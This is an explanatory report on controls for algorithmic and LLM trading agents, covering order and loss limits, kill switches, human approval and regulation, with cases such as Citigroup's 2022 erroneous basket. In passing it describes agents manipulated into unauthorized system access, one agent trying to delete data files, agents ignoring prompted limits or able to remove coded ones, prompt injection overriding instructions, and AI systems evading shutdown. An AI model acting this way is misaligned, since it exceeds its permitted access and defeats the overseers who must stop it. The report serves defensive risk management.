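The letter asked for answers by July 31. The SEC had published none by mid-August.

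Atkins's principle that firms answer for the tools they deploy doesn't settle the third and fourth of these points, because when a customer connects an outside agent to a Robinhood account, the customer deploys it. The letter quotes disclosures in which brokers offering such services state that they don't control, supervise or audit the agents. The agents' developers have so far worked largely outside securities regulation. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) adds that the law hasn't settled whether an autonomous agent that trades for a retail customer gives "investment advice", which would bring an adviser's duties. The principle fits the agents Robinhood has since built into its own app much better, because the broker supplies them.

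Breeden questioned the existing frameworks more broadly in her June speech, saying that they "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that relying on a human in the loop for everything an agent does is unlikely to be realistic. She thought more sophisticated governance might be necessary and raised the possibility of safeguards that could halt faulty agents across a whole market. She did not propose a specific rule, and her position is compatible with keeping the existing rules and adding to them.

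Neutral rules seem sufficient where the harm is visible in the order itself, as with a wrong price, an excessive size or a thousand duplicates. They are weaker where they assume that a firm or licensed person made the decision. The claim that early rules would hold back innovation has less evidence behind it. The SEC's 2010 analysis offers some support, because it found that fixed compliance costs burden small firms most. But unclear duties can also deter cautious brokers, and they favor competitors willing to take the legal risk.

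International bodies have so far issued guidance rather than binding rules. In June 2026 the FSB (2026) consulted on a "menu" of 12 practices for financial institutions that adopt AI. It published the final version on October 15, with additions on agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). Four practices cover governance of the whole institution, and eight cover individual AI systems, from the choice of technology to human oversight. One of the FSB's case studies describes a large life insurer that tested its agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to access systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files. The practices are voluntary, and institutions can adapt them to their size and risks.

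### Registration in India

India has gone further than the United States in regulating the algorithms that retail customers use. A February 2025 circular from its securities regulator, SEBI, *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading*, requires brokers to get an exchange's permission for each algorithm they offer. The exchange assigns each algorithm an identifier that must appear on every order it sends. Changes to an approved algorithm also need approval. An outside company that supplies an algorithm acts as the broker's agent, so the broker can't treat the algorithm as an unrelated company's product.

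SEBI also classes an algorithm as a "white box" if its logic is disclosed and a user could reproduce it, and as a "black box" otherwise. The supplier of a black box must register as a research analyst, keep a detailed report on the algorithm and register it again whenever its logic changes. An LLM trading agent would presumably be a black box, so its supplier might have to register it again after every change of model, and possibly after a change of prompt.

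This answers several of the House Democrats' questions in advance, but it slows releases. It also largely leaves out the hardest case, an LLM agent that a customer has put together at home. Customers who write their own algorithms have to register them only above a certain speed, which the exchanges initially set at ten orders a second. A small-scale version of Knight's router would exceed that threshold, but a homemade LLM agent may place only a few orders a day and still lose the whole account.

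## Limits on orders, positions and losses

A limit is a ceiling on one number, such as the size of an order or the day's loss. Like India's speed threshold, it catches only the malfunctions that push that number too high, so firms combine several limits.

### What each limit catches

Some limits apply to orders. ESMA expects a European firm to set all five of these for every instrument its algorithms trade, unless it can justify leaving one out:

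- **Price collar.** It rejects an order whose price is too far from a reference price, such as that of the last trade. It catches a misplaced decimal point or a price calculated from old data.
- **Maximum order value.** It rejects an order worth more than a set sum, and catches most orders that are simply too big.
- **Maximum order volume.** It rejects an order for more than a set number of shares or contracts. It works even when the software has the wrong price and so miscalculates the order's value.
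- **Message limit.** It caps how many orders, changes and cancellations a system may send in a given time, and catches software that has started to send them as fast as it can.
- **Throttle on repeated execution.** It switches a strategy off after a set number of runs, until a designated employee switches it back on. It catches a loop, including a slow one.

Other limits apply to what the orders add up to:

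- **Position limit.** It caps how much of an asset a system may hold or owe, preferably counting orders that have not traded yet. It catches a series of small orders that are each acceptable.
- **Firm-wide capital threshold.** It caps the exposure of all the firm's systems together, and catches several systems going wrong at once while each stays within its own limits.
- **Daily loss limit.** It stops a system that has lost a set amount since the start of the day. It catches trades of normal size that keep losing money.
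- **Separately funded account.** It contains only the money the owner is prepared to lose. Whatever the malfunction, the loss ends at the balance, as long as the system can't borrow or take on other obligations.

Suppose an algorithm is meant to buy $500,000 of a stock that trades at $50, or 10,000 shares. Because of a bug, it uses the dollar amount as the number of shares and tries to buy 500,000 shares for $25 million. It splits this parent order into 1,000 child orders of 500 shares and sends one a second, so the full purchase would take about 17 minutes. The table shows how much the algorithm buys with each limit alone.

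| Limit | Setting | Amount bought |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | 5% from the last price | $25 million |
| Maximum value or volume of the parent order | $2 million or 50,000 shares | Nothing |
| Maximum value or volume of each child order | $2 million or 50,000 shares | $25 million |
| Message limit | 50 a second | $25 million |
| Throttle on repeated execution | 200 child orders | $5 million |
| Position limit | $3 million in one stock | $3 million |
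| Firm-wide capital threshold | $100 million, of which $60 million is in use | $25 million |
| Daily loss limit | $100,000 | Up to $25 million |
| Separately funded account | $1 million, no borrowing | $1 million |

The cap on the parent order works best here because it takes effect before the first purchase. The daily loss limit is the last control to take effect. A fall of 0.4% would trigger it once the algorithm has bought all the shares, but by then the firm has the whole position to sell.

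A different bug would change the ranking. If the algorithm sent the correct $500,000 order 50 times, each order would be within the cap, and the firm would depend on the throttle, the position limit or the account balance to stop them.

### Parent orders and their slices

Limits on child orders alone do not meet ESMA's expectations because, as the table shows, each slice of a huge order can be small. The firm should also check the parent order, keep a running total of the child orders, and stop sending them when the total reaches the size of the parent.

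The two checks catch different faults. In the example, a running total wouldn't catch the error, because the child orders add up to a parent order that is wrong. At Knight, where the parent orders were correct, only a running total would have caught the fault.

Checking each order separately can miss a large position built from many small orders, which a cap on the total would catch. This matters a great deal for LLM trading agents, which may never create a parent order. If an agent decides afresh every hour to buy another $1,000 of the same stock, there is no overall order to check, so the position limit has to cap the total.

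### Hard blocks and soft blocks

A trader can override a soft block by confirming the order, but not a hard block. European firms must have hard blocks. ESMA strongly recommends adding soft ones at lower thresholds, so that a warning comes before a refusal.

Under ESMA's definition, neither the trader nor the trading desk can lift a hard block. Traders also may not get around one by splitting the rejected order. The firm has to review a limit thoroughly before anyone raises it, and the risk and compliance departments should take part in the review.

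A soft block should take some effort to override. ESMA suggests making the trader re-enter the order's details, and alerting monitoring staff when someone triggers several soft blocks.

Soft blocks are designed for a person to respond to. If an autonomous financial system triggers one at night, the order may wait until morning. The firm can also let the software confirm its own orders, but then the block won't stop any order that the software confirms. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a study of agents that trade options, describes a check of this kind at the American broker tastytrade. The agent first requests a trial run of its order and receives a token, which it must return within 60 seconds to place the real order. The same agent makes both requests, so the check confirms only that they match.

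### Citigroup's sale of May 2, 2022

On May 2, 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary meant to sell European shares worth $58 million but mistakenly created a basket of sell orders worth $444 billion. The order met both hard and soft blocks on the way, and an algorithm carried out the sales. The error is described in the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks and the largest investment firms.

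The order screen had one field for the value of the basket and another for the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. A unit cost about $7,684, so the system built a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. The trader then checked a field that normally shows the number of units multiplied by their price. The price feed was down that morning, so the field used −1 as the price and showed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected figure.

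A pop-up window listed 711 warnings, 65 of them from hard blocks and the rest from soft ones. It displayed 18 lines at a time, and the trader overrode all the soft blocks without scrolling through the list. The most useful warning, from a soft limit of $100 million on the whole basket, was at the bottom. That warning didn't give the basket's value because it also lacked market data. A final confirmation box showed the correct remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

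| What happened to the orders | Number of stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The algorithmic trading system did not accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| Controls suspended them after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| They stayed live until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket's value, and the soft blocks stopped none of it.

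The algorithm was spreading the sales over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion when the trader noticed a strange position and cancelled the order, about 14 minutes after placing it. An index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million, about 3.4% of what it had sold. The slow schedule was meant to get a good price, not to prevent accidents, but without it far more of the order would have reached the market in those 14 minutes.

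The order system had no hard limit on the total value of a basket. Such a limit would have cancelled the entire basket, and Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013. The London desk had a hard limit of $2 billion on each stock, but the trader's intended basket averaged about $166,000 per stock, so an order for a stock could be 12,000 times too large and still pass.

Another control suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved too far. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% during the volatile markets of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since. The control suspended only eight orders.

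The staff who might have warned the trader did not do so. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Another team's monitoring system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team sent its first email 20 minutes after the cancellation.

Within two weeks, Citigroup had added a $4 billion hard limit on baskets, cut the limit per stock to $250 million and returned the price threshold to 5%. The new basket limit would have stopped the $444 billion order, but a basket 60 times the intended size, about $3.5 billion, would still pass. The firm would then depend on its other limits, including a new one that compares each order with the stock's usual trading volume.

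The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA.

The Prudential Regulation Authority also found earlier problems with limits at the firm. From January 2020 to February 2021, traders in equity derivatives changed a maximum-value setting 985 times without the required approval. In May 2018, an exchange rejected an order for 3.5 million shares because it exceeded the exchange's limit of €20 million per order. Staff split the order and sent the first part, an order to buy 2 million shares at any price, without noticing that the exchange had also rejected the matching sale. The purchase drove the price up, and the firm lost $2.7 million when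 the price fell back the next morning. Splitting the order was normal, but the staff treated the rejection as a technicality and so did not check the whole transaction.

### Why an agent's limits must sit outside the model

A firm can tell an LLM trading agent in its prompt never to put more than 15% of the account into one asset. It can also have a separate program reject any order that would break this rule. The instruction can't replace the program, but it is useful because a model that follows it will waste less time on orders the program would reject.

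An instruction works only if the model still has it in its context, interprets it correctly and gives it priority. Yue's email agent lost an instruction when the software compressed a long conversation. A prompt injection can also cause the model to make an exception, because both the injection and the instruction reach it as text. The separate program only compares two numbers and doesn't process news articles, which could contain an injection.

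The model can also break a rule by accident while trying to follow it, because it has the facts wrong. Pash's agent sent its entire holding of tokens when it was trying to give away about $300 worth. A prompt that forbade gifts above $500 would not have stopped the transfer, but a wallet that checked the actual number of tokens against a limit would have.

Speed is another reason. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that TradingAgents, a published design in which LLMs in several roles exchange messages, takes more than 240 seconds per decision. A stop-loss, which sells a position once it has lost a set amount, would sell at least four minutes late if it had to wait for that decision.

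*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose et al., 2026) compared instructions with coded limits in 1,680 simulated trading sessions, using two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In half of the sessions the model had to buy a fixed quantity cheaply, and in the other half it acted as a market maker. The study's surveillance rules detected only self-matching, a violation in which a trader's new order trades with their own waiting order. This can mislead others about how much real trading is happening.

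When Sonnet acted as a market maker without controls, its own orders traded against each other in 10 of 30 sessions. A one-sentence reminder about proper conduct reduced this to 2 of 30. Pre-trade controls reduced it to zero, with or without the reminder, because they reject every order that would trade with another order from the same account. That result was certain in advance, so it isn't evidence that the model had learned the rule, but the firm doesn't need the model to learn it.

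The controls also reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills, the amount it both bought and sold, by about 15%, which is a real cost for a market maker. Most of the reduction came from a rule unrelated to self-matching, which barred the model from having orders waiting at more than two prices on the same side of the market. Of 89 rejected orders, 63 broke this rule, 16 would have matched with the model's own orders, and 9 exceeded a cap on the total quantity waiting. A firm could probably relax the first rule and keep the other two.

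The reminder also reduced Haiku's two-sided fills by roughly a fifth with no detectable benefit, since Haiku rarely matched with itself even without it. These results come from two models in a simple simulated market, and the drawbacks in real markets may differ.

In a live trial on Kalshi, Zhang and colleagues put risk guidance in their models' prompts and used code to cap each market at 15% of the account and to check that the account could pay for each trade. Wang and colleagues write that the models often ignored the prompted guidance and that only the coded limits held.

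A limit written in code works only if the agent cannot edit it, switch it off or reach the market by another route. The safest place for a limit is at the broker or in a separate program whose password the agent doesn't have. An agent that can run its own programs on the machine where the limit is stored might remove the limit, even if it is only trying to fix an error message.

### What published agents enforce

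In their September 2026 review, Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic designs for LLM trading agents. Seven came with code, and none of those enforces a stop-loss or a position limit outside the model. In four of the seven, the code lacks a component that the paper or documentation describes, including, in one case, an agent meant to manage risk.

None of the seven releases contains code to send orders to a market either. They are research prototypes, and their authors could reasonably leave the limits to whoever connects them to real money. But people build on such prototypes, and the most popular academic design has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Anyone who connects it to a broker needs to know that the limits are missing.

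The options study, from October, covers systems closer to real use. Wang and Saxena scored 26 systems, including all eight broker-provided interfaces for agents that they found. Of the 22 systems that can place orders, 10 enforce some limit outside the model on every order, counting mandatory human approval as a limit. Seven more have a limit that the agent can clear or disable. Only four calculate a trade's largest possible loss and enforce a ceiling on it before the order goes out.

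The official software that connects agents to the broker Webull contains checks on the value and quantity of orders. But these checks never run on options orders, because neither of the two functions that validate those orders calls them. As with Knight's unconnected limit, a reviewer who only asked whether the control existed would miss the gap. An engineer could find it in minutes by sending an oversized order of each type to a test account and seeing which ones the software rejects.

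These scores come from public code and documents. A broker may have further checks that outsiders can't see, and a firm using one of the open-source projects may have added its own. Wang and Saxena found no public report of an autonomous options agent causing a loss. One person made the initial scores, and an LLM helped with the later ones, so the exact counts are less certain than the general pattern.

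The best-protected systems were among the least used. Two hobby projects, one with no GitHub stars and one with three, each enforced eight of the study's 18 safeguards outside the model, while no broker's interface enforced more than three. Any customer of a broker can turn on its interface, so a missing check there matters more than one in a hobby project.

### How tight to set a limit

A limit needs to be loose enough to allow profitable trades but tight enough to protect against losses. Suppose the system from the running example, with its 1% yearly chance of a malfunction, has a position limit as its main control. Suppose also that closing a position after a malfunction costs 5% of its value, which is between Citigroup's 3.4% and Knight's 6.9%.

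A position limit of $1 billion then keeps the loss to $50 million, for an expected loss of $500,000 a year. Halving the limit would save $250,000 a year on average. But if positions above $500 million on the system's busiest days bring in an extra $2 million a year, the lower limit costs eight times what it saves. Raising the limit to $4 billion would be worse, because a malfunction could then cost at least $200 million, and the firm can lose only $150 million before it breaks its capital requirement.

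Zhang and colleagues faced the same choice when they set their cap at 15% of the account per market. They describe it as a compromise, because a model that correctly sees a 90% chance where the market price implies 60% should be able to bet heavily. Kelly's rule gives a figure for how heavily. For a contract that costs *q* dollars and pays $1 with probability *p*, the best fraction of the account to bet is

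(*p* − *q*) ÷ (1 − *q*)

With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.6, this is 75%. The cap allows a fifth of that. What it costs or saves depends on whether the model is right:

| | Long-run growth per bet at 75% | Long-run growth per bet at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| The model is right (90%) | +25% | +7% |
| The market is right (60%) | −27% | −1% |

A cap reduces profit if the model is usually right. But all six models in that trial lost money, and a looser cap would probably have made them lose it faster. This favours starting with a tight cap, as in a staged release.

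ESMA expects firms to base their limits on data, write down the reasoning and record how often each limit triggers. A hard limit that has never triggered may be too high to matter. If a soft limit triggers all day, traders learn to click through its warnings. Firms should also test the limits before using them, and again after an incident or a major change in the market. Temporary changes to a limit need an expiry date, as Citigroup's price threshold shows.

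For systems that act on AI output, ESMA adds that firms should consider the full range of signals the system might receive. An LLM agent's past orders are a poor guide to that range because its next order may be unlike any before it. It is safer for the firm to start with the loss it can bear and work back to the largest position it can allow.

### Losses that get past the limits

The coded limits in Zhang and colleagues' trial worked as intended but did not prevent the models' losses, because a limit of 15% of the account per market still lets a model bet the whole account across seven markets. If those bets depend on the same event, they can all lose together. Wang and colleagues' agent therefore also has a cap on the combined total of all contracts tied to one event.

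A daily loss limit would not have helped much either. The worst model lost 31% over 57 days, an average of about 0.6% a day, so a 2% daily limit might rarely have triggered. A drawdown limit is better suited to slow losses. It stops a system from opening new positions once the account has fallen by a set percentage from its highest value. For the model on Kalshi that peaked at $11,554, a 20% drawdown limit would have triggered at about $9,240, though the model's existing positions could have kept losing money.

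Any loss limit also depends on how the firm values its positions. Zhang and colleagues valued positions at the price they could be sold for at that moment. A contract bought for 50 cents that would sell for 48 immediately counts as a 4% loss under this method. A firm that uses the last traded price may discover its losses later, especially in assets that rarely trade.

A more serious weakness of stop-losses is that the sale may happen far below the set price, because an ordinary stop-loss becomes a market order when the price reaches that level. Suppose a trader with $10,000 borrows $40,000 and buys 1,000 shares at $50, with a stop-loss at $47.50. The planned loss is $2,500. If bad news comes out overnight and the stock opens at $38, the shares sell for about $38 and the trader loses about $12,000, which is $2,000 more than they had. If the stop-loss had triggered a limit order at $47 instead,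 the shares would not have sold and the loss could have grown. Only a smaller position or less borrowing would have kept the loss within the trader's $10,000.

A limit on order size can fail to limit losses when an agent sells options. Someone who sells a put option must buy 100 shares at a set price if the option's owner chooses to sell them. Wang and Saxena give the example of an agent that sells a put with a set price of $100, buys another at $95 as protection, and receives a net $1 per share. The agent can lose at most $400 with the second put and $9,900 without it. Both trades involve selling one contract, so a cap on the number of contracts sold treats them the same. If the agent sells a call, which can oblige it to deliver shares at a set price, and doesn't own the shares, its potential loss is unlimited.

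Of the 26 systems in the study, 13 can incur an unbounded loss, including six of the eight broker interfaces. Four of the 13 have a cap on size but no check that adds up all the parts of an order, calculates the worst possible loss and rejects the order if that loss exceeds a set amount. Brokers already do similar calculations to decide how much collateral to demand from customers. The check should also cover each part on its own, because an option meant to limit the loss might not trade.

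Funding an agent's account separately does not limit losses to that account if the agent can sell uncovered options. In 2018, after the price of natural gas jumped by 18%, a fund that had sold such options on it told about 290 clients that their balances were gone and that they might owe their broker more. Robinhood avoids this by not letting agents sell uncovered options. Its help page describes agents as only buying options, but its order tool also accepts sales of options covered by the account's cash or shares, and combinations with a fixed maximum loss. Either way, a customer should not be able to lose more than the money in the agent's account.

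## Kill switches and human supervision

A limit blocks orders that exceed it, but the system that sent them keeps running. If a malfunction stays within every limit, as a slow series of bad trades can, the firm has to stop the system. How much a kill switch helps depends on what it stops, how soon someone uses it and which orders and positions remain open afterward.

### Four things called a kill switch

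People use the term for four different actions, and none of them is complete on its own:

| Action | What it leaves |
|---|---|
| Cancel open orders | The system can send new orders, and the firm still has its positions |
| Refuse new orders | Orders already at the exchange can still trade, and the firm still has its positions |
| Cut the connection | Orders at the exchange may still trade, and the firm can't cancel them over that line or see what has traded |
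| Close all positions | The system can open new positions unless something also blocks its orders |

When a firm stops a trading system, it should usually block new orders first, then cancel open ones, then decide what to do with its positions. Cancelling open orders first would have done little against a fault like Knight's, because the router would have replaced them at once. If the firm cuts its connection to the exchange too early, it may be unable to cancel its open orders. Some exchanges cancel a member's orders automatically when its connection drops, but the firm has to know beforehand which ones do.

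Under RTS 6, the European Commission's regulation on algorithmic trading, a firm must at minimum be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the exchanges it uses. It must also know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order, which lets it stop one faulty algorithm without stopping them all. A separate article requires arrangements for shutting algorithms down and managing the remaining orders and positions without disrupting the market, but the firm doesn't have to close the positions.

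ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an official answer to a question about this rule, lets firms combine several switches with written procedures, as long as a single decision is enough to immediately withdraw all orders or any subset of them.

The PRA (2018) expects more of the firms it supervises in Britain. They must have both manual and automatic controls that stop trading or lock users out, and only a person may restart trading. The PRA also expects them to set out in advance what happens to orders already placed, and to check how quickly the procedure takes effect. These expectations cover ordinary currency trading, which the European rules do not.

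### At the firm, the broker or the exchange

A kill switch inside the firm can be the most precise, since the firm knows which algorithm sent each order. But it may run on the same servers as the faulty system and fail with it.

RTS 6 requires brokers that let clients trade under the broker's identifier to be able to stop a client's orders and suspend its access. But each broker sees only the orders that pass through it, so a firm that uses three brokers has to contact all three to stop all its trading.

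The exchange is the last resort for cancelling orders. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires it to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders when the member asks because it is technically unable to do so itself, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or when the exchange or a regulator has suspended trading. Cancelling orders does not reverse trades that have already happened.

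The switch for an LLM trading agent must also work without the model, for example by having the broker refuse the agent's orders. If someone types "stop" into a chat, the model still has to interpret the message, and it may be in the middle of a long decision. Wang and Saxena found that none of the 15 academic designs they reviewed describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model to respond.

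### What each second costs

Even a perfect switch does nothing until someone or something triggers it. The loss from a malfunction is roughly

loss = loss rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop) + cost of unwinding

The loss rate is the amount of money the system loses per second while it trades, for example by overpaying. Unwinding means closing the positions that remain after trading stops.

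Suppose a faulty system buys $1 million of shares a second and overpays by 0.1%, or $1,000 a second. Closing a $6 million position costs 0.25% of its value, and that percentage grows with the square root of the position's size, so closing a $600 million position costs 2.5%.

| | A person stops it | An automatic trigger stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | 2 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Time to decide | 7 minutes | None |
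| Time to stop | 1 minute | 1 second |
| Position when trading stops | $600 million | $6 million |
| Loss while trading | $600,000 | $6,000 |
| Cost of unwinding | $15 million | $15,000 |
| Total loss | $15.6 million | $21,000 |

The trigger is 100 times as fast, but it reduces the loss by a factor of more than 700 because a small position also costs less per dollar to close. No decision time is needed when the trigger fires because the firm already made the decision when it chose the threshold.

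The person spends seven of the ten minutes working out whether the alarm is real and finding someone authorized to act on it. If the firm cuts those seven minutes to one, the loss falls to about $4 million. Replacing the switch with one that works in 30 seconds instead of a minute saves only about $1.1 million.

### When stopping does harm

A kill switch can leave a firm worse off if it stops a system partway through a set of related trades. Suppose a system buys $100 million of shares and then hedges them by selling index futures, contracts whose price rises and falls with the market. If the market falls, the gain on the futures offsets the loss on the shares. But if the switch stops the system between the two trades, the firm holds the shares without the hedge, and a 3% fall in the market costs it $3 million.

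A simple rule that lets a stopped system send only orders that close positions would block the hedge, because selling the futures opens a new position. Either the program that takes over after a stop has to calculate the firm's combined risk, or a trader has to complete the hedge by hand.

A market maker's withdrawal also affects its customers. If the spread widens from 2 cents to 10 around the same midpoint, someone who buys 1,000 shares pays $40 more. The firm may break an agreement with an exchange to keep offering prices. The PRA expects risk managers to plan for malfunctions that stop trading as well as those that make it run out of control. It lists missed contractual obligations as a possible consequence.

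Closing all positions at once can be the most expensive option. In the example, selling $600 million of shares quickly costs $15 million. If selling them over several days cost 1%, the firm would pay $6 million, but a 3% price fall in the meantime would cost it up to $18 million more. The right choice depends on the market and on whether the firm can hedge while it sells. A program that closes positions automatically also needs accurate records. Knight's main monitor was late and inaccurate in heavy trading, and a program that relied on it could have sold shares the firm didn't have.

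Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, points out in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* that taking an AI system offline in the middle of payments or fraud screening, with nothing to replace it, is itself an operational incident. He recommends graduated controls that first slow the system down, then restrict what it may do, then require human approval, and only then stop it completely.

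False alarms make these costs more frequent. The automatic trigger in the example saves about $15.6 million per malfunction. If the chance of a malfunction is 1% a year, the expected saving is $156,000 a year. If each false alarm costs $20,000 in lost profit and broken hedges, eight a year cancel out that saving.

The firm can make the trigger less sensitive by requiring the warning signs to last 30 seconds instead of 5. This raises the loss from a real malfunction from $21,000 to about $207,000, but adds less than $2,000 a year to the expected loss. The change is worthwhile if it prevents even one false alarm every ten years.

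### Why a stopped system may start again

Trading firms build their systems to keep running after software crashes. A supervising program checks every few seconds whether the trading program responds, and if it doesn't, starts a new copy, perhaps in another data centre. When an engineer shuts down a malfunctioning trading program, the supervising program gets no response, just as it would after a crash, so it starts a new copy, which reads the same faulty data and continues trading.

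A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* discusses a proposal by British MPs to let the government order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. An AI system spread over several sites may move to another one, and the shutdown would interrupt unrelated services in the same building.

Commands can also remain active after the system that issued them is shut down. An exchange may fill an order before the request to cancel it arrives. Tasks waiting in a queue may still run after the model that created them has gone offline. If an agent has set up a standing order at a broker to buy $1,000 of a stock every week, switching off the agent does not cancel the order.

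To stop the system, the firm has to block the routes by which it acts. A-Team Insight recommends that firms be able to revoke the system's credentials, freeze its task queues and withdraw its permission to use particular tools. A firm can also have every copy of the system check a shared stop signal, kept outside the trading system, before it sends an order. A copy that can't read the signal should also stop. Staff need separate credentials for cancelling orders, because revoking the system's credentials could otherwise lock them out too.

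### Three ways for people to supervise

A person can approve each trade, approve only the trades above a threshold, or watch and step in. Unlike a kill switch, these controls depend on someone noticing that something is wrong.

Having a person approve each trade is practical only when there are few trades. At 30 seconds per decision, one person can approve 960 trades in an eight-hour day. Knight's router made that many in under a second. The market may also move while a trade waits for approval. Neither problem matters much for a customer whose agent trades twice a week, so Robinhood's default of asking about every trade suits such an account.

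An approval threshold reserves people's attention for large trades, but an agent can unintentionally avoid it by making many smaller ones. If only trades above $10,000 need approval, an agent can make a hundred purchases of $9,900 and spend $990,000 without any approval. The threshold should also apply to the running total, and a program outside the agent must calculate the amounts. By its own figure, Pash's agent was sending about $300 worth of tokens, so a rule that relied on that figure would not have triggered a request for approval.

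Human monitoring is the least restrictive method, and European firms must do it whatever other controls they use. RTS 6 requires real-time monitoring by both the trader in charge of an algorithm and risk staff who do not report to that trader. The risk staff matter because a trader may be slow to stop a strategy that has been making money. The firm's systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the event that triggers it. An algorithm trading $1 million of shares a second could trade $5 million before the alert, and the regulation requires staff to respond only "as soon as possible".

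### How well people catch errors

In the documented cases, people were slow to stop trading errors. Knight's staff saw the positions growing from the start of trading, but the router still ran for 45 minutes. At Citigroup, the trader noticed the position without help from the monitoring teams and cancelled the basket after about 14 minutes. The FCA called the firm's real-time monitoring ineffective and "too slow to escalate internal alerts". These cases are a biased sample, because regulators don't write reports about faults that someone stops within seconds, so the record can't show how often people succeed.

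Citigroup's error also came from a person rather than an autonomous system, but it is relevant to approvals because the trader was in the position of an approver. Seeing the correct total in the final confirmation box did not alert the trader, who already believed the order was fine.

Frequent warnings make this worse because almost all of them can be safely ignored. Suppose a monitoring system raises 20 alerts a day, or 5,000 a year, and a serious malfunction happens once a century. Only one alert in 500,000 would signal a serious malfunction, and an employee who dismissed every alert would probably be right for an entire career. Knight's staff had little reason to open the 97 automatic emails, and one of Citigroup's monitoring systems filtered out nearly all the suspension alerts it received.

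Attention also fades when nothing happens. In an experiment that the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a moving pointer for two hours and had to report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Watching a reliable trading system is similarly dull.

Bankers worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) surveyed American banking professionals, and 34% called this bias the greatest human risk to their AI safety arrangements, more than chose any other answer. The survey recorded opinions about the problem and didn't measure how often it occurs.

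People are better placed to catch slow errors. Barton and colleagues' agent kept trading for three weeks on a strategy its user had deleted. No alarm for speed or size would have gone off, but someone who compared a few of its orders with its current instructions each evening could have caught the error on the first day. FINRA suggests that firms store prompts and outputs, record which model version produced them, and have people check regularly for errors. Meghji describes slow errors as the worse danger for banks, giving the example of a drifting model that makes thousands of slightly wrong decisions a day for months, unnoticed because nobody set up monitoring.

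### Whether a human in the loop is enough

Many discussions of AI treat a "human in the loop", a person who must approve what the system does, as what makes the system acceptable. There is a serious argument for this, since a person knows things that nobody wrote into the limits. Anyone who saw that Pash's agent was about to give a stranger 5% of a token's supply would probably have asked why, even if no rule forbade it. Requiring approval also means that a named person can explain the decision and answer for it.

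The argument works if the person sees the decision before it takes effect, has accurate information, has time to think, and is willing to refuse. A trading firm can meet these conditions for a handful of decisions a day, but not for thousands an hour. This is why Breeden called it unrealistic to rely on a person for every action. Her objection does not rule out human approval for some actions.

Even where approval is practical, a good reviewer makes a bad trade less likely but doesn't make it smaller. Suppose a reviewer in the running example would catch 80% of malfunctions before they did any damage. The yearly chance of losing $1 billion would fall from 1% to 0.2%, and the expected loss from $10 million to $2 million. But the firm would still fail if the reviewer missed a malfunction, and the chance of that over ten years is about 2%. The control that caps the loss at $50 million reduces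 the expected loss to $0.5 million, and the firm would survive a malfunction. With both controls, the expected loss is $0.1 million.

Human approval alone is a weak reason to call an autonomous AI system acceptable when a single failure could ruin the firm, but it is a stronger reason when the worst loss is already bearable and the system makes few trades.

FINRA lists agents that act without human approval among the risks. It asks firms to consider where to involve a person but leaves the decision to them, and it doesn't recommend human approval for every action. It is best to involve a person in decisions that are rare, slow and hard to reverse, such as releasing a new version, raising a limit or sending money to a new recipient. Existing rules follow this pattern. The throttle in RTS 6 and the PRA's automatic kill switches can stop a system instantly, but only a person may restart it.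 That person can take time to decide, because a stopped system sends no new orders.

### How many firms have a tested switch

Nobody appears to have published a reliable count. The closest evidence on trading firms is the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, but the published findings don't mention kill switches. Some firms' algorithm inventories didn't name the people approved to operate each algorithm, which would make it slower to find out whom to call.

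For banks, one number has circulated widely in 2026: 72% of them supposedly lack kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting failures. It comes from the Wolters Kluwer survey. The company, which sells compliance services to banks, put this question to 230 American banking professionals in April 2026: "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" They had to choose one of four answers:

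- 37.83% chose regulatory reporting of AI failures.
- 34.35% chose kill-switch protocols.
- The remaining 28% chose compensating customers or preparing for attacks.

The first two answers add up to 72%, compared with 50% if everyone had answered at random, which suggests that bankers see these as relative weak points. Because the answers are relative, a bank with an excellent kill switch could still be in that group if its other arrangements were better still, and a bank with no switch could be outside it. The survey also counted people, not banks, and asked about areas such as lending, debt collection and fraud, not trading.

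Several accounts of the survey changed the meaning of its results. In its press release of May 28, Wolters Kluwer (2026) presented the 34.35% as meaning that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". American Banker's article gave the actual question, but its headline said that 72% of banks lacked both the switches and the reporting. Wang and Saxena then cited the survey as finding that 72% of US banks lack one or the other. Corporate Compliance Insights correctly described kill switches and reporting as the two areas in which respondents felt least prepared.

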